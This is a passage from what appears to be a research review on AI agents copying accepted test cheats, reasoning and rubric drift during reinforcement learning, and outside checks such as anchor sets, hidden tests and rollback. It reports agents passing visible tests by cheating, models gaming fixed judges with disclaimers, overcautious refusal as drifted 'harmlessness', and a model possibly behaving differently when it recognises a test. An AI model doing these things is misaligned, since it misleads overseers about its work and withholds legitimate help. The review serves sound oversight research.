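Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

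One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even without an example of cheating, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a sentence explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A cheat also shows other agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test, and this seems to contribute to copying too. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one of these cheats went on to cheat. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

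Telling agents that the record was for information only had little effect, reducing cheating by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 80%. A similar note helped Shao and colleagues' agents somewhat more. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better, especially before a cheat had been accepted. In one experiment without acceptance labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

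Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of the effect disappeared along with the text that had caused it, because the weights never changed in these experiments. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting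 effect if it entered a permanent shared memory or the data used to train the next model.

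## Words and grading criteria that change meaning during reinforcement learning

A model can keep giving correct answers while the words in its reasoning change meaning. A rubric, the written criteria a judge uses to score answers, can also change meaning even if its wording stays the same.

### Why a correct answer leaves the reasoning free

Many models, including Absolute-Zero, learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks only the final answer. If the answer passes, training makes the whole text more likely, including the unchecked reasoning.

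For a given question, the expected reward is:

expected reward = sum over all reasoning texts z of P(z) × P(correct answer | z)

Plain English, a mixture of languages and private shorthand all count equally in this sum if they lead to the correct answer equally often.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives examples from small models trained on school maths problems. In one problem, three customers buy one DVD each and two customers buy two each. A model rewarded for correct answers wrote that the total number of customers who bought two DVDs was 2 × 2 = 4, then added 3 and 4 and correctly answered seven. It had used "customers" to count DVDs. The reward reinforces such usage along with the arithmetic, so the next version of the model may be slightly more likely to repeat it.

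### Limits on drift and limits on reward

Sullivan and Koller define language drift with KL divergence:

language drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model text)

"Text" here covers both the reasoning and the answer. Drift is large if the model gives a very low probability to things people would write. Nobody can calculate drift, because nobody knows the full distribution of human text, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

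Sullivan and Koller first prove that rewarding a model for its answers sets no upper limit on drift. They mix the starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As the imaginary model's share grows, drift rises without limit and the reward never falls. Unlimited drift is therefore possible but not inevitable, and they note that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

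Supervised training, in which a model imitates written solutions, limits how far the model can move from human language, because a model that moved too far would get worse at predicting those solutions. The limit may be very high, and the proof that it exists assumes a fixed source of solutions that gives every possible text some probability. A model that imitates its own latest outputs has no fixed source, so the proof does not cover it.

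Their third theorem shows that loosening any cap on drift raises the maximum reward a model can reach. The proof assumes that vocabulary and text length are finite, that the reward depends only on the final answer, and that human text gives every answer, including every wrong one, some probability. The best possible model would give only the most likely correct answer, which makes its drift infinite by this measure. A model under any finite cap must therefore give other answers occasionally.

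Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers of the most advanced models cannot keep reasoning readable without harming performance. The theorem does not establish that, because drift can increase even if the reasoning does not change. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model writes the same reasoning but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001), or about 0.37. Raising its accuracy to 99.9999% raises its drift to about 1.06. Capping drift at 0.37 would lower the model's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and its reasoning would match people's with or without the cap.

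Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that meaning would still have changed. If a model repeated people's faulty reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, yet answered correctly, it would have to mean something different by that reasoning. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain words, which would also count as drift because people seldom write it. Sullivan and Koller leave open how quickly the cost grows in practice, and they have not yet tested this theorem experimentally.

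### New tasks and different seeds

The experiments compared training with answer-based rewards to training by imitation of written solutions. They used GSM8K and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each run was repeated with five random seeds.

To estimate drift, the researchers cut off each piece of reasoning at ten different points and had three other language models guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. They then repeated the test with models from the other seeds making the guesses.

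In the table, a negative legibility figure means reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. The legibility figures compare versions with similar accuracy, while the accuracy figures come from the best version of each run.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After imitation | Legibility to other models | Legibility across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
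| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but after solving one it kept writing and invented new questions. About two thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow, while Qwen's did not. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reward training causes language drift when a task is new to the model.

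That conclusion rests on one dataset and three models, and Qwen may differ from the other two in ways besides its familiarity with the task. Training a single model on tasks of increasing novelty would be a better test. The legibility score also depends on how early the answer becomes clear. In the published examples, reward-trained Llama often restates facts before calculating, which could lower its score even if every word keeps its usual meaning.

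The results across seeds suggest that each reward-trained Llama or Gemma run drifted in a different direction. If so, a model trained on the same tasks as another might not be good at monitoring the other's reasoning. Some of the gap between the reward-trained and imitation runs is unsurprising, because the imitation runs all copied the same solutions.

### What readable reasoning costs

Evidence is mixed on how much keeping reasoning readable reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese. Penalizing the switching made its reasoning more readable but reduced its performance. They also cite an experiment in which deleting illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using those passages.

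Other results show no such tradeoff. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on reasoning in Greek, cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy earned reward. Adding a reward for consistency solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning was sufficient, meaning that GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding sufficiency to the reward increased sufficiency and left accuracy about the same. The increase remained when they removed paraphrases of the question from the reasoning, so it was not simply due to the model repeating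 the question.

They also took eight tasks on which the reasoning had become almost useless to a reader, and had the model imitate examples of a stronger model's reasoning before reward training. Accuracy had levelled off at about 30% without this step, but now generally rose with the number of examples, reaching roughly 50% to 63%. With 512 examples, the reasoning was sufficient about 75% of the time. Readability and accuracy clearly improved together here, although the examples may also have taught the model how to solve the tasks.

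These findings are consistent with the theorem, which concerns the maximum possible reward. Trained models usually fall well short of that maximum, so requiring them to stay readable may not reduce their reward. None of the findings that showed no loss comes from the hardest problems, where Sullivan and Koller expect the conflict to matter most.

### How "mathematical accuracy" can move

A rubric often contains criteria such as "mathematical accuracy", and a judge decides whether each answer meets them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe three ways in which the meaning of such a criterion can shift without any change in its wording:

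- **The answers change.** Early in training, "mathematical accuracy" may mostly separate correct sums from incorrect ones. Once the sums are right, the same words have to separate sound proofs from proofs with subtle gaps.
- **The model exploits the wording.** It might learn that the judge passes answers that claim to have checked every calculation.
- **The judge changes.** If the judge keeps training on new answers, it may begin to accept a proof that it would once have rejected.

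Semantic drift in the strict sense occurs only when the judge changes. A model that exploits a fixed judge is reward hacking. Either can make a high score less meaningful.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions while keeping the rubric and the judge fixed. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

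The types of mistakes the judges made barely changed during training. A judge might accept an answer that met only one of two requirements, or give credit for a claim that the answer only implied. The model produced more answers that led to these mistakes.

Shan and Shao propose a way to measure drift in a criterion:

drift at step t = 1 − correlation between the judge's scores at step t and its scores at the start

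The judge scores the same fixed set of answers each time. Nobody has yet tested this measure on rubrics. It always gives a drift of zero for a frozen judge that scores consistently, so it would have missed the whole rise from 39% to 65%. It would also miss a judge that became more lenient towards every answer equally, because the correlation would stay at 1. Comparing the training judge with a stronger one on the model's latest answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, can reveal both problems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a similar comparison every 20 training steps.

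### How EvoLM rewrites its criteria

Shan and Shao's main evidence for drift is *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), but in that study the wording of the grading criteria changes while the judge stays the same. *EvoLM* trained one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write the criteria for scoring the answers, alternating between 50 steps on answers and 50 on criteria. The judge, a smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, applied the criteria.

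The reward for a set of criteria was:

reward = 0.7 × (score of a recent answer − score of an older answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

The older answer came from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The system treated the recent one as better by default and used no human labels.

Over 1,000 steps, the average length of a criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters. Short labels such as "Keyword Frequency" fell from 23.5% of criteria at step 100 to 0.3% at the end, while the share containing a specific value, such as a number or formula, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One question was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before this training, the model wrote criteria for the judge to check each step of the method. By the end, 80% of the weight was on a criterion that stated the answer, 144, and linked it to the perimeter.

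That precision came partly from training and partly from the instructions for writing criteria. The instructions told the model to include the expected answer when a question had a short one, and to give it a very high weight. The number 144 was already in the criteria by step 100.

Making the criterion more specific helped, because 144 is correct and a small judge can look for a number more reliably than it can check a proof. The model also scored higher with these criteria, averaging 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 67.5% when the criteria came from Qwen3-8B without this training. But no step in the loop checked the number. If the model had written 140, the criterion would have looked just as precise, and the judge would have rewarded a wrong answer.

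Criteria can also become more specific while covering less. One task was to write a 500-word article with three sections. At step 100, word count made up 10% of the rubric's weight. At step 1,000, the rubric's criteria were longer and more detailed, but none of them mentioned length.

For a question from someone overwhelmed by dread, the weight on empathetic language fell from 30% to 10%, while the weight on practical coping strategies ended at 60%. Whether this change in priorities is an improvement depends on what the person needs. These are single examples, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

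Some of the improvement also depended on which model was the judge. The trained criteria raised the original judge's accuracy on a test of safety comparisons from 25.0% to 43.5%. When Mistral-7B applied the same criteria, its accuracy fell from 38.5% to 31.9%.

### The same steps for "avoids harm"

A normative criterion such as "harmlessness" can change in the same ways. Shan and Shao report that over-training in Constitutional AI, a method that trains models with written principles, produced boilerplate and overly harsh answers. They describe this as the meaning of "harmlessness" shifting from avoiding harm towards refusing anything sensitive. But a model could learn the same behaviour by exploiting a fixed reward, so the behaviour does not establish that the model's concept of harm changed.

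In a hypothetical example, a medical assistant answers parents who ask how much painkiller to give a child, and one criterion in its rubric is "avoids harm".

1. At first, the judge passes answers that give a safe dose and fails those that give a dangerous one.
2. The assistant learns that the judge also tends to pass answers that end by advising the parent to see a doctor, even if the dose is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy real safety criteria in this way.
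3. The judge trains on the answers it has passed, nearly all of which now contain this advice. It starts to fail safe answers that leave it out. The criterion still reads "avoids harm", but in practice it has come to mean "refers the parent to a doctor".
4. The system rewrites the criterion to make it easier to apply. One possible version is "gives no more than the maximum dose for the child's weight". Another is "advises the parent to consult a doctor".

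The version about the dose makes one part of the original criterion more precise, but other criteria would have to cover the rest. The version about the doctor preserves the judge's mistake. Both are specific and easy to check, and a reward like EvoLM's might well be higher for the one about the doctor, because that version clearly separates the assistant's recent answers from its older ones.

Two answers would show whether a grader is scoring safety or only the presence of a disclaimer. The grader should fail an answer that gives a dangerous dose followed by a disclaimer, and pass one that gives a safe dose without a disclaimer. Someone outside the training loop has to decide which dose is safe.

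## Checks kept outside the learning loop

When a judge's scores for a system fall, either the system has got worse or the judge has changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. Companies often update the models behind their services without notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model graded, but not in a consistent direction.

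### Anchor sets

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two explanations with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring begins, the judge scores every anchor item. The average difference between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline.
2. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor item for every five new items from the system.
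3. One statistical test checks whether the judge's difference from the human labels has moved away from the baseline.
4. A separate test checks whether the judge's scores for the system's new answers have fallen.
5. If only one test raises an alarm, the method blames the judge or the system accordingly. If both do, it blames the judge, unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the other one.

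The anchor items and their human labels never change, even when the system does, so they provide an outside reference for measuring its accuracy. NELL's developers, by contrast, had to estimate accuracy from agreement between classifiers.

### A test that stays valid at any time

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. Repeating the test after every new item creates many more chances for a false alarm. When Li did this with a standard test, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

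Li's own test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. With all scores between 0 and 1, each re-scored anchor item gives a value:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor item by:

1 + λ × (baseline value of g − new value of g)

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g equals its baseline on average, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If the judge becomes harsher, g falls and the wealth tends to grow. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, detects a judge that has become more lenient.

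The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100. If the bets are fair, wealth that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 (Ville's inequality). Li's main experiment used ten series of bets, one for each of five grading criteria in each of two directions, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. This limit covers the whole run, however often someone looks at the results.

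Suppose the baseline is 0.50 and the judge starts scoring every item 0.2 lower, which lowers g to 0.40. With λ at 1, each anchor item multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and the alarm sounds after 49 anchor items, or about 245 new items. If the judge scored items only 0.05 lower, the alarm would take 187 anchor items. Real scores vary, so the wealth grows less smoothly.

### Four possible outcomes

Li tested the method on chatbot answers in runs of 1,200 items. Any change started at item 300. The table covers 60 runs of each kind, with 200 anchor items and a judge whose scores Li had lowered by about 0.25. The anchor alarm could follow the system alarm by up to 50 items.

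| What changed | Scores on anchor items | No alarm | System blamed | Judge blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stay the same | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System | Stay the same | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| Judge | Fall | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Both | Fall | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The false-alarm rate was 2 in 60, or about 3%. When both the judge and the system had changed, the method flagged only the judge. Li designed it this way because a changed judge cannot provide reliable evidence about the system. A real decline in the system therefore goes unreported until someone recalibrates the judge.

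The anchor test also has to detect a change in the judge before the altered scores trigger the system alarm. With only 50 anchor items and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The system alarm had gone off about 300 items before the anchor test detected the change.

Li also tested two real changes, an upgrade from one Gemini model to another and a stricter grading prompt, and repeated everything on summaries of online posts. The delays below are medians counted from the change, and the detection rates exclude alarms before it.

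| Change in the judge | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Model upgrade, slightly more lenient | 97% detected, 498 items | 83% detected, 555 items |
| Stricter prompt | 97% detected, 370 items | 100% detected, 205 items |
| Artificial drop | 97% detected, 120 items | 100% detected, 140 items |

The stricter prompt was the harder case for identifying the right cause, because it lowered the scores that the system test monitored. That test detects only falls in scores, so the lenient upgrade could not have triggered it. With the stricter prompt and a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

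### Changes that an average misses

Li's test tracks the judge's average difference from the human labels, which can stay almost the same while individual scores change. After the Gemini upgrade, the average correctness score for chatbot answers changed by only 0.008, but the two versions gave the same score to just 70% of the answers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three models gave the same machine learning research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, although it wrote specific comments on each. If a research group had used the scores to select the best 30%, the upgrade would have changed 59% of the selection. Judged by its average score alone, the new version would only seem more lenient, and no adjustment to the scores could recover the lost distinctions between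 proposals.

One proposal is an audit of about 200 calls to the judge before developers upgrade it. If the new scores bunch together, developers should not use the new judge. If the order of the items has changed by more than the judge's ordinary variation, they should re-score everything. If only the average has moved, they can correct for it.

Anchor items can also exaggerate a change. The new version of Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on Zhang and Yang's anchor items, but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the anchor items were deliberately flawed or flawless, so they were not typical of the proposals the judge would normally score.

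### How an unchanged judge ages

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, if the cases it judges change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift, although it is closer to concept drift in the statistical sense. An anchor set would not detect it, because the judge would still give the old items the same scores.

Researchers tested AI judges on shopping-chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. At intervals, their program used the human ratings to improve the judge's prompt. Midway through each run, between two of these updates, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of ratings.

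In one set of runs, a judge using an adapted prompt with a rewritten rubric was off by 0.37 points just before the change and, with the same prompt, by 0.66 just after it. The original, unadapted prompt's error seems to have fallen over the same period, from roughly 0.8 to 0.6. The adapted prompt had probably become too specialised in the earlier conversations. After two more updates its error was 0.52, lower than the original prompt's but higher than before the change. Kleinkop and colleagues also assumed that correct human ratings arrive immediately, which rarely happens in practice.

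Judges can similarly become less accurate as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older, weaker models to train judges to tell correct from incorrect answers to difficult maths problems. The judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points on answers from newer, stronger models, with a drop in all nine combinations of judge and training method.

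The other results suggest that newer answers are not simply harder to judge. Judges trained on newer answers were better at judging newer answers than older ones in eight of the nine combinations. Retraining on newer answers also improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) likewise found that a judge gained more from training on the current model's answers than on old ones, and that training on old answers could make it worse.

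A judge therefore needs to be updated, but updating it inside the loop lets its standard drift. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that improves both coding agents and the judges that review their code. The system keeps each judge fixed for a period, after which a new judge can replace it only by scoring higher on a fixed set of labelled examples. If a new judge takes over, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one, so that it never compares scores from different standards.

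If every judge's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the full labelled set, a replacement judge can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. For example, if the estimates are within two percentage points, the replacement can be at most four points less accurate. The resulting coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system without a changing judge. The difference also reflects the benefit of adding code review, so it does not show how much the labelled examples helped on their own.

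### Hidden tests for self-improving agents

An outside check can also decide whether a system keeps an update. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games, and tests for those programs. Each model could revise both over ten rounds. At the end, the programs for all 35 combinations of model and game scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the tests the models had written, but 15 of the programs played worse than random moves.

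One remedy, SEAL, plays hidden games with the old and new programs after each round. If the new program does clearly worse, SEAL restores the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. SEAL raised the final score on the game Breakout for all six models tested, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash.

Hiding the scores from the agents seems to have helped. Five of the six models did worse when the agents could see the scores. One fell from 35.1 to 12.7, although the results varied widely over three runs.

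Much of the benefit came from being able to undo changes. With equal numbers of proposed changes, the average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to restore the old version, and 15.4 with SEAL. The hidden games were also an imperfect guide. In one run, SEAL approved a change that raised the score on its hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in a separate evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8.

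### Keep or roll back

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, apply a similar check to robots and self-driving cars. A policy here is the model that controls the machine. Each round of their method, SealedLoop, has four steps:

1. The researchers fix a set of test conditions and a scoring rule, and hide both from the training process.
2. The system trains a new policy using its own judge.
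3. The old and new policies face the same hidden conditions, and a statistical test compares their scores.
4. The system keeps the new policy if the test confirms an improvement. Otherwise it rolls back to the old one.

After each pair of scores, the test updates a range of plausible values for the average improvement. It accepts the new policy if the whole range is above zero and rejects it if the whole range is below zero. If the evaluation budget runs out before either happens, the old policy stays.

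The test uses the same kind of betting as Li's. For each decision, it has at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that is no better or rejecting one that is no worse. This guarantee requires the hidden conditions to be independent of the new policy, and hiding them prevents training from fitting the policy to them.

These chances add up over many rounds. Over five decisions, the chance of at least one error could reach 25%, although in simulations of the robot-arm experiment the chance of wrongly accepting a policy was 5.7% or less. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides one error limit among the rounds, so the chance of any wrong decision in the whole run stays below that limit. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also requires every change to pass a test with a fixed error budget.

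In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm learned to put groceries in a basket. The system judged its own attempts with a classifier that looked at the final camera images. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failed attempts as successes, some because the gripper was still holding the object at the edge of the basket. Over nine runs, the classifier kept 13 updates, one of which was worse than the policy it replaced, and rejected three real improvements. In nine other runs, the hidden test kept 12 updates.

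The final policies did not differ much. From familiar starting positions, the success rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points when decisions were based on the hidden test and 21 when they were based on the classifier. From new starting positions, the gains were only 6 and 2 points, respectively, so an improvement confirmed under the hidden conditions carried over only partly.

The check made a larger difference in simulated driving, where the system trained on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore and the hidden test used data from Boston. In six runs that relied on its own judge, the system kept three updates, all of which made its driving in Boston worse. It kept no updates in the three runs that used the hidden test.

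Huang and colleagues divide the amount by which a system overstates its progress into two parts:

reported gain − hidden-test gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is the reported gain minus the true gain on the system's own data. The transfer gap is the part of that true gain that does not carry over to the hidden conditions. In the driving runs where the judge trained on its own preferences, the system overstated its first-round gain by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judge error accounted for 0.070 of this and the transfer gap for about 0.025.

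A better judge reduces only the first part. In a separate set of runs, even perfectly accurate scores on the system's own data would have let through 8 of 15 updates, all of which made driving in Boston worse.

The researchers also checked whether their test would accept real improvements, since a test that rejected everything would also have kept out the bad updates. Among 76 pairs of driving policies, it accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 declines. In a driving loop designed to improve, the final score in Boston rose from 0.638 to 0.674 with the hidden test and to 0.649 with the system's own judge. It rose further, to 0.689, with accurate scores on the system's own data, because the gains in this loop carried over and the hidden test was inconclusive on many small ones.

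Finally, they tested one published update on a full-size electric van. In all six blind pairs of drives, the updated policy got further into a left-hand curve, by an average of 10.4 metres, but neither version completed it. The statistical test was still inconclusive.

### What outside checks can miss

An outside check covers only the concepts in its test items. If the anchor items for harm leave out theft by carers, for instance, a judge could stop treating it as harm without triggering an alarm. Li acknowledges that a change in only one topic is also harder to detect, because the test combines all topics. Separate tests for each topic would help, but each would have fewer anchor items and need stronger evidence.

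New situations cause similar problems. A policy tested in Boston may fail in a city with different roads, and a judge may agree with every old label but misjudge a kind of request that nobody had made when the labels were written. Li suggests relabelling the anchor items periodically as standards change, but new kinds of cases would also require new items.

The effect of wrong original labels depends on how the check uses them. Li's method measures change from a baseline, so a judge that shares the labellers' mistake passes as long as it keeps making it, and may raise an alarm if it stops. Iacob and colleagues' system would favour judges that repeat the error. To partly address the limits of its labels, the system also rewards new judges for rejecting work that an earlier judge accepted. This made its reviewers of scientific papers equally strict with human and AI authors, but it could also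 penalise work that the earlier judge was right to accept.

Test items can also leak into training. Huang and colleagues blocked the training process from reading the hidden files and checked that it had not read them. They tested the robot arm under new conditions in every round. The driving test reused the same Boston data, so each decision revealed a little about those data. Iacob and colleagues kept another set of examples out of the search and used it only for the final evaluation.

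A model can still recognise that it is being tested when the test items are hidden. It could then apply one standard to anything that looks like a test and another to ordinary requests, so its anchor scores would stay the same while its everyday behaviour drifted. Li mixed anchor items with ordinary ones, which might make them harder to recognise, but did not try the method on a judge that behaves differently when tested.

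## When a change in a system's values counts as corruption

An outside check can show that a system now applies a concept differently, but someone still has to decide whether the change is for the worse. This is easy to decide if the system has started to classify persistent browser cookies as baked goods. A change in its view of fairness is harder to judge, because the new view may be an error or an improvement.

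### The 2023 agenda

The research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs* named drift in self-training as a safety problem. In it, Pope summarised work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. Pope expected AI systems to take over more and more of their own improvement. He thought changes to training data carried more risk than changes to architecture, because most of a model's behaviour comes from its data.

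One of the agenda's concerns is bias amplification. Suppose a model with a slight bias against some group cleans its own training data by removing texts it rates as factually implausible. It will tend to remove favourable texts about the group and keep hostile ones, and the next model will learn from what is left. The effect accumulates even if the bias stays constant. If half the texts about the group are favourable at first, and each round removes 2% of the remaining favourable texts but no hostile ones, the favourable share falls to 40% after 20 rounds. Pope expected the bias to grow as well, since each model learns from more skewed text than the last.

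The agenda also covers semantic drift, in which the meanings of a model's own words change. This makes it harder for people to give the model useful feedback or to work out why it makes the decisions it does.

For value drift, Pope distinguishes first-order values, the ability to satisfy human preferences in a single interaction, from second-order values, the ability to remain stable and aligned with those preferences over time. A model could answer every question well today and still lack second-order values, because current training gives it little feedback about stability over many rounds. Second-order values require both stability and alignment, which conflict if people's preferences change or if the model's values were wrong to begin with.

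Pope's proposed remedies include tying concepts to stable reference points outside the system. He does not say what those reference points would be for a concept like fairness.

### What its authors later tested

The agenda planned two projects. One was a benchmark of whether a model can recognise influences on its own values and judge whether they are desirable. The other was an automatic way to discover how training has changed a model's behaviour, without deciding in advance what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, presented a method of this second kind:

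1. The original model and the changed model answer the same prompts, which the researchers have sorted into groups of related ones.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ.
3. Another language model uses this description to score new answers, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. A statistical test keeps only the descriptions that help to tell the two models apart, with a correction for testing many descriptions at once.

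In one case, the researchers changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by editing its weights directly. On prompts about personality and values, an average of 41 of the 135 descriptions passed the test. The edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also endorsed dominance more often and was more likely to justify harm or deception, which the researchers call "ethical drift". An existing benchmark that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word showed almost no change.

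The evidence for ethical drift is only suggestive. Using the descriptions that passed, the scoring model correctly ranked pairs of answers from the two models about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ethical drift is a theme from a machine-written summary of those descriptions, and the researchers did not test the themes separately. They studied three kinds of change, but not repeated self-training, which is the agenda's main subject.

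In another case, a model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 rejected harm more consistently than the original and emphasized honesty more. The method detects welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so a person has to judge which are which.

### How far the record of word lists carries over

There are good reasons to expect values to drift the way word lists did. Developers can label only a small fraction of the situations in which harm or fairness matters. One accepted error can lead to others, as when a customer service agent came to prefer refunds after a single refund was rated well. The scores inside the loop can stay high throughout because they measure consistency, not correctness.

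The main objection is that a language model starts with far more than the five names that seeded McIntosh and Curran's list of diseases. Before any self-training, it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including discussions of unfair wages, trials, referees and shares of a cake. A wrong label for one case conflicts with much of what it has learned. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values it intends its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude to reason with human concepts by default because it learned from human text. Cao and colleagues' probe results fit this view, since models that had stopped refusing harmful requests still distinguished the flagrant ones from harmless requests internally.

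But in human writing, "fair" can mean equal shares, shares according to need, or shares according to effort, and a model learns all of these meanings. Pretraining makes it unlikely that "fair" will come to mean something no person would recognise, as "card game" did when NELL filled the category with casino spam. It protects much less against a shift from one human meaning to another.

### How later training moves a model's views

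Later training can also quickly change which views a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 questions about contested topics to models at many points during training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama 3 model learned to imitate the answers in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. The shift was essentially complete after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, the probability of a supportive answer rose instead, by 0.15. Both datasets are mainly intended to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

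The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually had less effect on the views they expressed, though one method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues think the effects were usually small because the two answers in a typical pair express much the same view, so they wrote pairs that took opposite sides. DPO then raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they opposed it.

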